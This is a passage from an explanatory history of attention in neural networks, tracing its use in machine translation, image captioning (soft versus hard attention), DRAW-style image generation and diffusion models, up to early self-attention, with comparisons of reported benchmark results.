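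Britz and colleagues were surprised by how poorly the second version without attention did. They observed that attention led to much larger gradient updates to the decoder's states, and suggested that it acts more like a "weighted skip connection", a shortcut that lets gradients flow through the network, than like a memory that the decoder consults. They left open the rival explanation based on training, that attention is "purely a vehicle for easier optimization".

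*Deep Recurrent Models with Fast-Forward Connections for Neural Machine Translation* (2016) describes a partial test of that explanation. Its networks have many layers, with shortcuts between them that make training easier. The version without attention did much better than Sutskever and colleagues' four-layer network at nearly all sentence lengths. On long sentences, however, it did worse than the version with attention, which showed no decline even beyond 70 words. Better training can therefore narrow the gap, but it did not close it for long sentences.

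### Wider and narrower

Attention gives the network a larger hypothesis space than the plain encoder-decoder has. Bahdanau and colleagues' network becomes the plain one if its context vector is always the final state of the left-to-right encoder. The attention network can come close to this by giving almost all the weight to the last annotation, which contains that state, and ignoring the half of that annotation that comes from the right-to-left encoder. The match is only approximate because softmax never gives a weight of exactly zero. The attention network can also compute many functions that the plain one cannot, because it can use a different context vector for each output word.

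However, this hypothesis space is small compared with that of a network that could combine the annotations in any way. The annotations of a 50-word sentence contain 100,000 numbers. An unrestricted linear map from them to a 2,000-number context vector needs 100,000 × 2,000 = 200 million weights, and twice as many for a 100-word sentence. The scoring network needs 1 million weights for W, 2 million for U and 1,000 for v, about 3 million in total for a sentence of any length. It shares weights across positions, as a convolutional layer does, but without the assumption that related items are close together.

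Attention also limits the context vector to a weighted average of the annotations, with positive weights that add up to one. Each number in the context vector must therefore lie between the smallest and largest corresponding numbers in the annotations. Attention cannot add two annotations together or subtract one from another, although later layers can transform the average. Reordering the annotations reorders their scores in the same way and leaves the average unchanged, so any information about position has to be in the annotations themselves.

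But attention calculates each word's influence from the sentence and the translation so far, whereas a linear map gives the third word the same influence in every sentence. The linear map cannot reproduce attention, even with 200 million weights. Only a much more general function of all the annotations would include attention as a special case.

Attention made the hypothesis space of the first neural translators larger, so the idea that it shrinks that space does not explain why it improved on them. The idea does help explain why the expansion was practical. About 3 million additional scoring weights gave the network access to every word of the source sentence, and longer sentences required no more weights. Soft attention also doesn't restrict how much the network reads. Cho, Courville and Bengio (2015), in *Describing Multimedia Content using Attention-based Encoder–Decoder Networks*, distinguish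 two purposes of attention, reducing computation and extracting the most relevant information for each piece of the output. Soft attention serves only the second purpose.

### Narrower attention and Google's system

Researchers soon tried restricting attention further. Alex Graves had already done so in his 2013 network for generating handwriting, in which attention could move only forward through the text. Bahdanau and colleagues considered this too severe for translation, since languages order their words differently.

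*Effective Approaches to Attention-based Neural Machine Translation* (Luong, Pham and Manning, 2015) compared *global* attention, which covers all source words, with *local* attention, which covers a window of 21. One local version centers the window for output word t on source word t. The other predicts the center from the decoder's state and multiplies the attention weights by a bell curve around it. A word five places from the center keeps 61% of its weight, and a word ten places away keeps 14%. Unlike hard attention, this version needs no reinforcement learning.

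They also tried simpler scoring functions. "Dot" multiplies the decoder's state and the source word's vector number by number and adds up the products, and "general" puts a learned table of weights between the two. The BLEU scores for English-German translation were as follows:

| Attention | Dot | General |
|---|---|---|
| Global | 18.6 | 17.3 |
| Local, predicted center | 18.0 | 19.0 |
| Local, center at the same position | trained poorly | 18.6 |

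Narrowing the window improved results with one scoring function and worsened them with the other. The best local version beat the best global one by 0.4 points, which is weak evidence that restriction itself helps. The restriction was also mild, since a window of 21 words covers most or all of many sentences.

Luong and colleagues' network scored 14.0 without attention. Adding a version of global attention that computes the weights from the decoder's state alone, without comparing it with the source words, raised the score to 16.8. Feeding each step's attention result into the next step raised it to 18.1, close to the 18.6 of the best global version that compares the state with the source words. Much of the benefit seems to come from giving the decoder direct access to the separate source vectors, even when the method of choosing among them is crude.

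Learned attention weights are also imprecise. Cheng, Shen and colleagues (2015), in *Agreement-based Joint Training for Bidirectional Attention-based Neural Machine Translation*, compared them with human word alignments for Chinese and English. Taking the source word with the largest weight as the match gave error rates of 52% to 55%, while conventional alignment programs had about 30%. The weights for each output word tended to be spread over too many source words.

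Cheng and colleagues responded by training a Chinese-to-English network and an English-to-Chinese network together, adding a term to the training objective that rewards them for agreeing on which words correspond. The error rates fell to about 47%, and BLEU rose by 0.5 to 2.0 points on five Chinese-to-English test sets. The extra term makes training favor some functions over others without changing the set of functions the networks can compute. The result is better evidence that an inductive bias helps than the comparison of window sizes is, although the gain is much smaller than the gain from adding attention.

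By 2016 attention was part of a production system. *Google's Neural Machine Translation System* (Wu, Schuster and colleagues, 2016) describes a network with eight LSTM layers in the encoder and eight in the decoder, connected by an attention network with one hidden layer of 1,024 units. The system split rare words into smaller pieces, which largely solved the problem of unknown words. A single network scored 38.95 on the English-French test, compared with 37.0 for the best phrase-based system.

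Wu and colleagues also asked people to rate translations from 0 to 6. For English to Spanish, the old phrase-based system averaged 4.89, the new one 5.43 and human translators 5.50. They reported that the new system reduced errors by about 60% on average, meaning it closed that share of the gap between the old system and human translators. The sentences were short and came from Wikipedia and news sites. The two systems differed in almost every respect, so the improvement doesn't measure the effect of attention alone.

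The ratings also exposed a weakness of BLEU. When Wu and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a group of eight networks directly for higher BLEU, the score rose from 40.35 to 41.16, but the human rating went from 4.46 to 4.44. They left this step out of their experiments on Google's own data.

Speed shaped how they used attention. A layer that reads in both directions must finish the whole sentence before the next layer can start, so they made only the bottom encoder layer bidirectional. Also for speed, the decoder's bottom layer computed the attention weights and passed the context vector to all the layers above. The recurrent layers still had to process words one after another, a limit the transformer later removed by dropping recurrence.

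## 2015: Soft and hard attention in image captioning

Image captioning resembles translation, with an image in place of the source sentence. In late 2014 several research groups built captioners on the encoder-decoder design. A convolutional network turned the image into one vector, and a language model, usually a recurrent network, turned that vector into a sentence. In *Show, Attend and Tell*, Xu, Ba and colleagues (2015) instead gave the decoder access to separate parts of the image. They built a soft-attention version and a hard-attention version with the same encoder, decoder and scoring network.

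### From image to words

Xu and colleagues used a convolutional network already trained to classify ImageNet photographs and kept its weights fixed. The network takes an image of 224 by 224 pixels and halves its width and height four times, which leaves a grid of 14 by 14 positions. Each of the 196 positions has a vector of 512 numbers that describes one patch of the image, and neighboring patches overlap heavily. Most earlier captioners had used a convolutional network's top layer, which summarizes the whole image in a single vector and can lose details that a good description needs.

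The decoder is an LSTM that generates one word at a time from a vocabulary of 10,000. Before each word, a small network scores all 196 vectors against the decoder's current state, and softmax turns the scores into attention weights, as in Bahdanau and colleagues' translation network. The decoder then updates its state using the context vector, the previous word and its old state. Its initial state comes from the unweighted average of the 196 vectors.

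The 196 vectors contain 100,352 numbers, so an unrestricted linear map from them to a single vector of 512 numbers would need about 51 million weights. As in translation, attention avoided the need for so many weights while letting the decoder represent more functions than it could with a single fixed vector.

### Hard attention

In the hard version, the attention weights are probabilities. The decoder draws one of the 196 positions at random according to these probabilities, and the vector at that position becomes the context vector. Training maximizes the same kind of lower bound that Ba and colleagues had used for house numbers. The bound covers every possible sequence of positions, one for each word, and a ten-word caption has 196^10 of these, or about 8 × 10^22. Xu and colleagues therefore sampled sequences. For image vectors a, a correct caption y and a sampled sequence s, they adjusted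 the weights W in the direction

∂log p(y | s, a)/∂W + λᵣ (log p(y | s, a) − b) ∂log p(s | a)/∂W + λₑ ∂H/∂W

The first term trains the decoder to predict the caption from the positions it drew. The second is the REINFORCE update, with the caption's log-probability as the reward and b as the baseline. b is a running average that combines 90% of its previous value with 10% of the newest log-probability. The third term uses H, the entropy of the position probabilities, which measures how evenly they are spread, to keep the decoder from settling on a few positions too early. λᵣ and λₑ set the strength of the last two terms.

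Training was still noisy even with these measures, so the "hard" network learned partly from soft attention. For each image, it had a 50% chance of using the weighted average of the vectors instead of a sampled one.

### Soft attention as an approximation

The soft version always uses the weighted average, Σᵢ αᵢaᵢ, which is the expected value of the vector that the hard version would draw.

Predicting a word exactly under hard attention would require computing a prediction from every position and averaging the predictions, using the attention weights. Soft attention averages the vectors first and makes one prediction from the result. The two methods would give identical predictions if every step after the average were linear, but the LSTM and the final softmax over words are not. Xu and colleagues argue that the difference is small. They approximate the LSTM as linear. For the softmax, averaging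 the input scores gives the normalized geometric mean of the predictions, which is usually close to their ordinary mean.

Averaging the scores first is a good approximation to averaging the probabilities when the positions roughly agree or when one of them has nearly all the weight. Suppose two positions have a weight of 0.5 each and the decoder must choose between "dog" and "cat". If "dog" leads by a score of 2 at one position and the words tie at the other, the probabilities of "dog" are 0.88 and 0.50, with a mean of 0.69. Averaging the scores first gives a lead of 1 and a probability of 0.73. If "dog" instead leads by 6 at one position and trails by 2 at the other, the mean probability is 0.56, but the averaged scores give 0.88.

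### Covering the whole image

The weights for each word add up to one across the image, but nothing in the softmax prevents the decoder from returning to the same spot for every word. Xu and colleagues added a penalty to the soft version's training objective:

λ Σᵢ (1 − Σₜ αₜᵢ)²

The inner sum is the total weight that position i receives over the whole caption, and the penalty pushes this total toward one. A ten-word caption has only ten units of weight to share among 196 positions, so the totals cannot all reach one. For a caption of C words, the penalty expands to λ(196 − 2C + S), where S is the sum of the squared totals. The caption's length fixes 196 − 2C, and S is smallest when every position receives the same total, about 0.05 for ten words.

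The penalty leaves the set of functions unchanged but raises the loss for some of them, so it is an inductive bias that training can override. Xu and colleagues found that it was important for raising the BLEU score and led to richer descriptions. They also gave the soft decoder a gate, a number between 0 and 1 that scales the context vector before each word. With the gate, the attention weights concentrated more on objects.

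### The results

Xu and colleagues tested both versions on Microsoft COCO, a collection of 82,783 photographs with at least five human captions each. BLEU-1 counts matching single words, and BLEU-4 counts matching sequences of up to four words. METEOR also counts synonyms and words with the same stem as matches.

| Score | Soft attention | Hard attention | Log-bilinear model, no attention | Google's LSTM captioner, no attention | Karpathy and Li's recurrent network |
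|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU-1 | 70.7 | 71.8 | 70.8 | 66.6 | 64.2 |
| BLEU-2 | 49.2 | 50.4 | 48.9 | 46.1 | 45.1 |
| BLEU-3 | 34.4 | 35.7 | 34.4 | 32.9 | 30.4 |
| BLEU-4 | 24.3 | 25.0 | 24.3 | 24.6 | 20.3 |
| METEOR | 23.90 | 23.04 | 20.03 | not reported | not reported |

Soft attention scored no better on BLEU than the log-bilinear model, a simpler language model without recurrence, and hard attention scored only 0.7 to 1.5 points higher. On METEOR, both attention models scored 3 to 4 points higher than the log-bilinear model.

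Several differences besides attention could have affected these scores. The attention models used lower-level image features than the models that received a single vector, and Xu and colleagues suggest that these features and their training penalties contributed to the METEOR gain. Google's score came from several networks combined, while each attention score came from one. Google also split the images into training and test sets differently, although Xu and colleagues found that this made little difference. They did not report a cleaner comparison, in which the same decoder receives the plain average of the 196 vectors at every step.

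If attention helps by restricting the hypothesis space, its advantage should shrink as the training set grows. Xu and colleagues also tested their models on two smaller datasets, Flickr8k and Flickr30k. The table shows how far each attention model outperformed the log-bilinear model.

| Collection | Images | BLEU-4, soft | BLEU-4, hard | METEOR, soft | METEOR, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flickr8k | 8,000 | +1.8 | +3.6 | +1.6 | +3.0 |
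| Flickr30k | 30,000 | +2.0 | +2.8 | +1.6 | +1.6 |
| COCO | 82,783 | 0.0 | +0.7 | +3.9 | +3.0 |

The BLEU-4 lead is smallest on the largest collection, as the restriction account predicts, but the METEOR lead is at least as large there as on the other collections. The collections also differ in ways other than size, so the results do not settle whether the account is correct.

Cho and colleagues report in their 2015 review that human judges in a public captioning contest on COCO images rated 26.2% of the captions from a combination of attention models as good as or better than a human caption. Google's captioner, which didn't use attention, reached 27.3%, and human captions reached 63.8%. Attention had made a far larger difference in translation. One likely reason is that the images had a fixed size and the captions were short, so a single vector was less of a bottleneck than it was for a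 50-word sentence.

### Why soft attention won

Hard attention had a higher BLEU-4 score than soft attention on all three datasets, by 0.7 to 1.8 points. Its METEOR score was higher on Flickr8k, lower on COCO and about the same on Flickr30k. Accuracy therefore does not explain why soft attention became the standard choice.

In principle, hard attention can serve both of the purposes that Cho and colleagues distinguish, saving computation and focusing on what matters, while soft attention serves only the second. In Xu and colleagues' captioner, however, hard attention saved almost no computation, because the convolutional network computes all 196 vectors before the first word and the decoder scores all of them before drawing each position. Training with hard attention also required the random sampling, the baseline and the entropy term, whereas soft attention needed only backpropagation. On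 COCO, the soft attention model finished training in under three days on one GPU.

de Santana Correia and Colombini (2021), in *Neural Attention Models in Deep Learning*, describe the same contrast in terms from psychology. Glimpse networks have *selective* attention, which shuts out everything except the chosen part. Soft encoder-decoder networks have *divided* attention, which gives some parts more weight than others but excludes none.

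### Where the network looks and where people look

Xu and colleagues displayed the attention weights as bright areas on the photographs and judged that the weights matched human intuition very well. They based this judgment on selected examples, and researchers later measured the match.

*Attention Correctness in Neural Image Captioning* (Liu, Mao and colleagues, 2016) measured how much of the soft attention weight fell inside the region of a photograph that people had marked for each noun phrase. When the network had to reproduce human captions, the share was 0.38, compared with 0.32 for weights spread evenly over the image. When it wrote its own captions, the share for phrases that matched a phrase in a human caption was 0.52, compared with 0.40 for even weights. Attention did better than even weights in both cases, but much of the weight still fell outside the correct region.

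Liu and colleagues then added a term to the training objective that rewarded the network for placing weight on the marked region. The share for human captions rose to 0.43, and BLEU-4 on Flickr30k rose from 20.1 to 21.0. Like the agreement training that Cheng and colleagues used in translation, the added term favored certain attention weights and brought a modest gain without changing which functions the network could compute.

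In *Human Attention in Image Captioning*, He, Tavakoli and colleagues (2019) compared soft attention with human gaze, which is not the same as the regions people mark. They tracked the eyes of five people describing 1,000 photographs aloud, then scored each map by how far it rose above its own average at the points where people looked. Soft attention scored 1.13, while a model that predicts eye-catching parts of an image without knowing the caption scored 1.62. Across images, the similarity between the network's attention and human gaze had almost no correlation with caption quality (0.01 for location and −0.05 for timing).

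*Paying Attention to Descriptions Generated by Image Captioning Models* (2017) reports that better captioners agree more closely with human attention. However, it measured agreement by which objects the captions mentioned and in what order, not by the networks' attention weights. A network can describe what people look at even if its attention weights don't match their gaze.

He and colleagues also restricted attention by modifying a captioner to predict where people would look and let soft attention choose only among regions around those points. BLEU-4 rose from 19.1 to 22.0 on Flickr30k and from 28.1 to 30.3 on COCO. The relative gain was about twice as large on Flickr30k, the smaller dataset, which fits the idea that a restriction helps most when examples are scarce. But the modified network also learned from additional gaze data and processed each region separately, so the restriction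 may not account for the whole gain.

More recent measurements show that soft attention may select little. Christian, Haputhanthri and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Alignment Between Humans and Vision-Language Models*, trained four captioners on the same data, including one with a convolutional encoder, an LSTM decoder and soft attention. They compared the networks' attention with the gaze of people who described the same 200 images. The LSTM captioner's correlation with human gaze was 89% of the correlation between one person's gaze and another's, while the same encoder with a transformer decoder reached 60%.

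Yet the LSTM captioner spread its weight over the equivalent of about 195 of the 196 positions, while people concentrated on about 26. Its weights could still correlate highly with human gaze because Christian and colleagues compared only the ranking of positions, regardless of how much their weights differed. They also averaged the weights over all the words in a caption, so attention for individual words may have been sharper. They note that diffuse maps may match human gaze partly because people also look around an image before deciding what to describe.

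### Captioning in 2025 and 2026

Transformers have replaced recurrent networks in image captioning, according to Albadarneh, Hammo and Al-Kadi's survey of work from 2018 to 2024, *Attention-Based Transformer Models for Image Captioning Across Languages* (2025). *Modality-Aware Feature Matching in Visual and Vision-Language Applications* (2025) describes some of the steps in this change. OSCAR added the names of detected objects to its input, SimVLM treated the image as the opening of a text that a language model continues, and BLIP-2 connected an image encoder to a large language model. Captioning is now one of many tasks for such vision-language models, and *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026) notes that it also tests how well they represent images.

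These general models can also predict human gaze to some extent. According to *Emergent Goal-Directed Attention in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026), their stated predictions match human gaze better when the model and the person have the same goal, even though developers do not typically train these models on gaze data. This finding does not concern the models' attention weights.

*CapProbe* (Huang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) compared captions from thirteen vision-language models released between May 2024 and June 2026, using the prompt "Please describe this image in detail." The captions averaged 173 to 561 tokens, which is too long for BLEU to be useful, because two good descriptions of that length may share few word sequences. Huang and colleagues instead gave each caption to a separate language model, which had to answer multiple-choice questions about the image without seeing it, or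 reply that the caption did not contain the answer.

Gemini 3.1 Pro's captions led to correct answers on 68.7% of the 25,650 questions, the highest score, while GPT-4o's led to 34.4%. Gemini 3.1 Pro had also helped write the questions, which may have favored its captions. When the language model chose an answer, it was right 93% to 94% of the time for every captioner. The captioners differed mainly in how much of the image they described.

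## 2015: Attention in image generation

A network that generates images can use attention to control where it draws, just as a captioner uses it to select parts of a finished image. DRAW, which Gregor and colleagues introduced in 2015, adds to a small part of an image at each step. Its attention windows have soft edges, so backpropagation can train the whole network. Two earlier networks had used soft windows on text and on a memory.

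### Windows that backpropagation can move

Graves (2013), in *Generating Sequences With Recurrent Neural Networks*, trained a recurrent network to write a given text by hand, as a sequence of pen movements. The recordings have about 25 pen positions per letter, but the number varies, and the data do not show where one letter ends and the next begins. At each step t, the network gives letter number u the weight

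φ(t, u) = Σₖ αₖ exp(−βₖ (κₖ − u)²)

and receives the sum of the letters' vectors multiplied by these weights. Each term is a bell curve over the text, where κ is the center, β controls the width and α the height. Graves used ten curves, so 30 numbers control the window however long the text is. At each step the network adds a positive amount to every κ, so the window can only move forward. Graves found that predicting these offsets, rather than absolute positions, was essential for matching letters to pen strokes. Both methods can represent a steady movement through the text, but training found it only with the offsets.

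*Neural Turing Machines* (Graves, Wayne and Danihelka, 2014) gave a network a separate memory, a table of 128 rows with 20 numbers each. The network reads by taking a weighted average of the rows. It writes by partly erasing each row and adding new numbers, in proportion to a second set of weights. It can find a row by content, comparing each row with a vector it produces, or by location, shifting the previous step's weights to neighboring rows.

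They trained this network to copy random sequences of up to 20 items. It then copied sequences of 50 with few mistakes, while an LSTM without the memory failed soon after 20. In another task, the network had to recall which item followed a given one in a list. It reached almost zero error within about 30,000 training sequences, while the LSTM had not done so after a million.

Searching by content can do everything searching by location can, because a row can include its own position. Yet Graves and colleagues found that a separate location mechanism was essential for some forms of generalization. It acted as an inductive bias, because it made certain solutions easier to learn without letting the network represent any new ones.

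### How DRAW builds an image

DRAW is a *variational autoencoder*, which consists of two networks. The encoder learns to compress an image into a code, a short list of numbers, and the decoder learns to rebuild the image from the code. For each number in the code, the encoder produces a bell curve, and the decoder receives a random draw from that curve. Training also pushes these curves toward a standard bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. After training, the decoder can therefore turn random numbers drawn from the standard curve into a new image, without the encoder.

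An ordinary variational autoencoder produces the whole image in one pass. DRAW uses one LSTM as its encoder and another as its decoder, and builds the image over many steps, 64 for handwritten digits. It keeps a *canvas* c with one number for each pixel. Each training step has five parts.

1. DRAW converts the canvas to values between 0 and 1 and subtracts them from the original image x, which gives an error image x̂.
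2. The *read* operation extracts information from x and x̂.
3. The encoder updates its state from this information and the decoder's previous state, and produces the curves for a new code zₜ.
4. The decoder updates its state hₜ from a random draw of zₜ.
5. The *write* operation adds the decoder's output to the canvas: cₜ = cₜ₋₁ + write(hₜ).

The final canvas gives the probability that each pixel is white. To generate a new image, DRAW needs only the last two parts, with random codes. The training loss is

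L = −log D(x | c_T) + Σₜ KL(Q(zₜ) ‖ P(zₜ))

The first term is large when the final canvas gives the original image a low probability. The KL in the second term measures how far the encoder's curves Q are from the standard curves P, which indicates how much information the codes carry. The sum of the two terms is an upper bound on the negative log-probability of the image, measured in *nats* (about 1.44 bits each).

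### A window set by five numbers

Without attention, DRAW reads both images in full at every step and writes to the entire canvas. With attention, it reads through an N by N grid of bell-shaped filters, each of which produces one number. The decoder's state determines five numbers for the grid: the two coordinates of its center (g_X and g_Y), the spacing between filters δ, their width σ² and an intensity γ. The horizontal position of the filters in column i is

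μᵢ = g_X + (i − N/2 − 0.5) δ

and those filters give pixel column a the weight

F_X[i, a] = exp(−(a − μᵢ)² / 2σ²) / Z

where Z makes each filter's weights sum to one. The vertical weights F_Y follow the same formula. The two operations are then

read = γ [F_Y x F_Xᵀ, F_Y x̂ F_Xᵀ]

write = (1/γ̂) F̂_Yᵀ w F̂_X

Reading shrinks a region of each image to an N by N patch. Writing does the reverse, spreading a patch w from the decoder over a region of the canvas. The hats on γ and F mark a second set of five numbers, which lets DRAW read in one place and write in another.

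The spacing controls the trade-off between area and detail. Suppose a 12 by 12 grid of filters is centered on a 100 by 100 image. With a spacing of 9, the filters are at pixels 1, 10, 19 and so on up to 100, so the patch covers the whole image but has only one value for every nine pixels in each direction. With a spacing of 1, the filters run from pixel 45 to pixel 56, and narrow filters reproduce this small region in nearly full detail. A digit 28 pixels wide fits the grid at a spacing of about 2.5. The patch contains 144 numbers in all three cases.

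An unrestricted linear map from 10,000 pixels to 144 numbers would need 1.44 million weights. With a decoder of 256 units, DRAW needs 1,285 parameters to compute the five numbers. As in translation, however, a fixed linear map cannot reproduce the mechanism.

Every filter gives every pixel some weight. de Santana Correia and Colombini therefore describe DRAW as dividing its attention among all pixels, although it passes only the patch to later steps. Backpropagation can calculate how slightly shifting or zooming the window would affect the error, so DRAW can be trained without reinforcement learning. Pixels far outside the window have almost no influence on this calculation. Gregor and colleagues scaled the five numbers so that an untrained network starts with a window covering roughly the whole image.

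### DRAW with and without attention

Gregor and colleagues compared their model with and without attention on images of handwritten digits, 28 by 28 pixels, with each pixel either black or white. The upper bound on the negative log-probability was 87.40 nats per test image without attention and 80.97 with it, a difference of about 9 bits. The best earlier model in their comparison had an estimated 84.13 nats.

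At each step in this experiment, the encoder received a 2 by 2 patch from the image and another from the error image, eight numbers in all, and the decoder wrote a 5 by 5 patch. Without attention, the encoder received 1,568 numbers per step. If both encoders had 256 units, the one without attention needed about 1.6 million weights for these inputs and the one with attention about 8,000.

This is the cleanest comparison so far in the history of attention, since the two versions, as Gregor and colleagues describe them, differ only in how they read and write. The large reduction in weights fits the idea that attention works by shrinking the hypothesis space. But Gregor and colleagues report no training error for the digits, so the gain may have come from easier training rather than better generalization.

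*Layer Normalization* (2016) reports 82.36 nats for DRAW trained with the same number of steps and units. It used a different black-and-white version of the digits, so the small difference from 80.97 may not mean much.

Gregor and colleagues also trained DRAW to generate house numbers, using regions of 54 by 54 pixels cut from 231,053 photographs. They judged the generated images indistinguishable from real photographs to the naked eye. DRAW never overfitted these data, even after long training. A smaller hypothesis space would not be expected to help a network that still underfits its training examples. The images generated after training on CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 varied training photographs of 32 by 32 pixels, were blurry.

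### Cluttered digits again

A classifier can also use the same read operation. Gregor and colleagues tested this on the 100 by 100 pixel images of digits among clutter that Mnih and colleagues had used for their hard glimpse model.

| Network | Numbers per glimpse | Test error |
|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network | whole image at once | 14.35% |
| Hard glimpses, four | 576 | 9.41% |
| Hard glimpses, eight | 576 | 8.11% |
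| Differentiable glimpses, four | 144 | 4.18% |
| Differentiable glimpses, eight | 144 | 3.36% |

The differentiable network made less than half as many errors as the hard-attention network, although each glimpse passed on a quarter as many numbers. Its filters apply to all 10,000 pixels at every glimpse, so it did not read less of the image. The lower error rate must therefore come from restricting what reaches the recurrent network, from easier training, or from both.

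Easier training probably explains much of the gap between the two glimpse networks, since backpropagation gives far more precise updates than trial and error. But the differentiable network also used an LSTM instead of a simpler recurrent layer, and it could adjust its zoom, whereas the hard-attention network always took four patches of fixed size. Easy training is not enough for low error, since the convolutional network also learned by backpropagation and had the highest error.

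### Images from captions

Mansimov, Parisotto and colleagues (2015), in *Generating Images from Captions with Attention*, extended DRAW to draw what a caption describes. Their network, alignDRAW, has two kinds of attention. It writes through moving windows, and before each of its 32 steps it takes a weighted average of the caption's words, using the scoring method from Bahdanau and colleagues' translation network.

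Mansimov and colleagues trained their model on the COCO photographs, shrunk to 32 by 32 pixels. It could draw school buses in red, green or blue, though every school bus described in the training captions was yellow. It also produced a plausible image for "A stop sign is flying in blue skies". The cats and dogs it drew were hard to tell apart. Because the images were blurry, Mansimov and colleagues sharpened them with a separate network, which made them look better but lowered their measured probability.

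To test the attention over words, they trained a version without it and had each network rank 100 images by how well they fit a caption. The network with word attention ranked the right image first 3.0% of the time, and the one without it 2.8%. The images the two networks generated were about equally similar to the real ones, with scores of 0.156 and 0.155 on a scale from −1 to 1. Two ordinary variational autoencoders ranked the right image first 1.0% of the time, which is about chance, but their images were at least as similar to the real ones.

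Mansimov and colleagues found no significant connection between the words the network weighted most at each step and the patch it drew. In a simpler test with captions such as "The digit three is at the top of the digit one", the network did attend to each digit's word while drawing that digit. Word attention can therefore learn a useful match between words and parts of an image, but it did not improve the results on these tiny photographs.

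### Were moving windows necessary?

Gregor and colleagues believed selective attention to be "crucial to large scale image generation". They did not test this, as the largest images they generated were 60 by 60 pixels. Within a year, networks without moving windows had outperformed DRAW.

Gregor, Besse and colleagues (2016), in *Towards Conceptual Compression*, replaced DRAW's attention windows with convolutional layers. They kept the canvas and the repeated corrections because they had found it very difficult to get satisfactory results from a single pass.

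The other main competing method generated images one pixel at a time, predicting each pixel from the earlier ones. *Pixel Recurrent Neural Networks* (van den Oord, Kalchbrenner and Kavukcuoglu, 2016) presented a recurrent version, PixelRNN, and a convolutional version, PixelCNN. The table gives negative log-probabilities, where lower is better. The values for DRAW and its convolutional successor are upper bounds.

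| Network | Digits, nats per image | CIFAR-10, bits per color value |
|---|---|---|
| DRAW | 80.97 | 4.13 |
| Convolutional DRAW | not reported | 3.58 |
| PixelCNN | 81.30 | 3.14 |
| PixelRNN | 79.20 | 3.00 |

DRAW was still competitive on digits but far behind on photographs. Each CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 color values, so the gap between DRAW and its convolutional successor is about 1,700 bits per image. Like attention, convolution restricts the hypothesis space, but its restriction is fixed.

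The pixel-by-pixel networks did better the more of the image they could use. PixelRNN can use all earlier pixels, and PixelCNN can use the fewest. A third version, which can use part of the earlier image, scored 3.07, between the two. Van den Oord and colleagues concluded that a large field of view is important, the opposite of what one would expect if reading less were the advantage.

Results in *PixelVAE* (2016) suggest that moving attention windows were one of several ways to improve a variational autoencoder. On handwritten digits, a plain convolutional version reached a bound of 87.41 nats (lower is better), almost the same as DRAW without attention. Adding pixel-by-pixel prediction reduced the bound to 79.66, slightly better than DRAW with attention.

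### Attention in diffusion models

Most leading image generators are now *diffusion models*. During training, such a model receives images with random noise added and learns to predict the noise. To generate an image, it starts from pure noise and removes a little at a time. Like DRAW, it works in steps, but each step changes the whole image.

Early diffusion models combined convolutional layers with self-attention. *DiCo* (Ai, Fan et al., 2025) reports that transformers have gradually replaced these designs, including in the image generators Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX and the video generator Sora. In a diffusion transformer, each token represents a small patch of the image and can attend to every other patch, so the network no longer has to choose a single window at each step.

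In practice, attention in image generators is mostly local. Ai and colleagues found that in three diffusion transformers, including FLUX, most of each patch's attention weight went to neighboring patches. *Can We Achieve Efficient Diffusion without Self-Attention?* (2025) limited every self-attention layer in Stable Diffusion to windows of 13 by 13 positions, and the images remained coherent. *CoD-Lite* (2026) describes a similar pattern in a diffusion model for compressing images, where attention became more local as the noise decreased.

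An, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *On Inductive Biases That Enable Generalization of Diffusion Transformers*, tested whether this locality helps a network learn from few examples. They trained 12-layer transformers on 32×32-pixel images and limited attention in some of the early layers to small windows, which left the number of weights unchanged. The table gives the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which measures how far the statistics of generated images are from those of real ones, so lower is better.

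| Attention in the early layers | Faces, 10,000 images | Faces, 100,000 images | ImageNet, 10,000 images | ImageNet, 100,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted | 9.69 | 2.63 | 52.57 | 17.31 |
| Six layers, windows 3 to 13 wide | 8.46 | 2.55 | 43.87 | 18.07 |
| Nine layers, windows 3 to 7 wide | 7.23 | 3.10 | 29.25 | 23.79 |

The tighter restriction gave the best results on both datasets with 10,000 images and the worst with 100,000, as one would expect if restriction helps by reducing sample complexity. The unrestricted transformers also became more local as An and colleagues increased the training set from 10 images to 100,000, so these models learned from data much of the locality that the windows impose.

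The effect also depended on which layers were restricted. On 10,000 faces, the transformer scored 9.69 without restriction, 8.46 with its first six layers restricted, and 18.07 with its last six restricted (lower is better). Restriction therefore helps only when it suits both the task and the layers it is applied to.

Ai and colleagues went further and replaced self-attention entirely with convolution. This alone made the images worse, and many of the network's channels (the separate features it computes at each position) stayed nearly inactive. They restored quality by averaging each channel over the whole image and using the averages to strengthen some channels and weaken others. Their network, DiCo, reached an FID of 2.05 on ImageNet at 256 by 256 pixels, compared with 2.27 for a diffusion transformer with about as many weights, and ran 2.7 times as fast. DiCo also has a different layout,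 with connections between early and late layers, so the gain in quality does not come only from replacing attention.

DiCo generates images from a category label, which it can apply equally to every position. A text prompt may describe different things in different places, so attention still has a clear role in matching words to parts of the image. In Stable Diffusion 3, image patches and words attend to each other in the same layers. *Concurrence of Symmetry Breaking and Nonlocality Phase Transitions in Diffusion Models* (2026) restricts each patch in that model to attending to nearby patches, but leaves attention to the words unrestricted so that the prompt can still influence every patch. According to the paper, information from distant patches can still spread through successive layers, so even small windows do not make a deep network strictly local.

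## 2016 to 2020: The transformer and the growth of text models

In the translation, captioning and image generation models of 2014 and 2015, attention assisted a recurrent network that processed a sequence one element at a time. Over the next two years, researchers applied attention to the words of a single sentence and then removed the recurrent network, which produced the transformer.

### Attention within a sentence

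A recurrent network that reads a sentence must fit all the words so far into one hidden state, much as the first neural translators had to fit a whole sentence into a fixed-length vector. Cheng, Dong and Lapata (2016), in *Long Short-Term Memory-Networks for Machine Reading*, let an LSTM attend at each word to its stored states for all previous words. The network uses the same kind of scoring as Bahdanau and colleagues' translator, and the weighted average of the stored states replaces the previous state in the LSTM's update. Cheng and colleagues called this intra-attention, but it is now usually called self-attention.

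They tested the network on about a million words of English text by measuring its *perplexity*, the exponential of the average negative log-probability of each word. A perplexity of 100 means that the network's predictions are as uncertain as a choice among 100 equally likely words. Intra-attention reduced the perplexity from 115 to 108 with one layer and from 115 to 102 with three. But the network still had to process the words one at a time.

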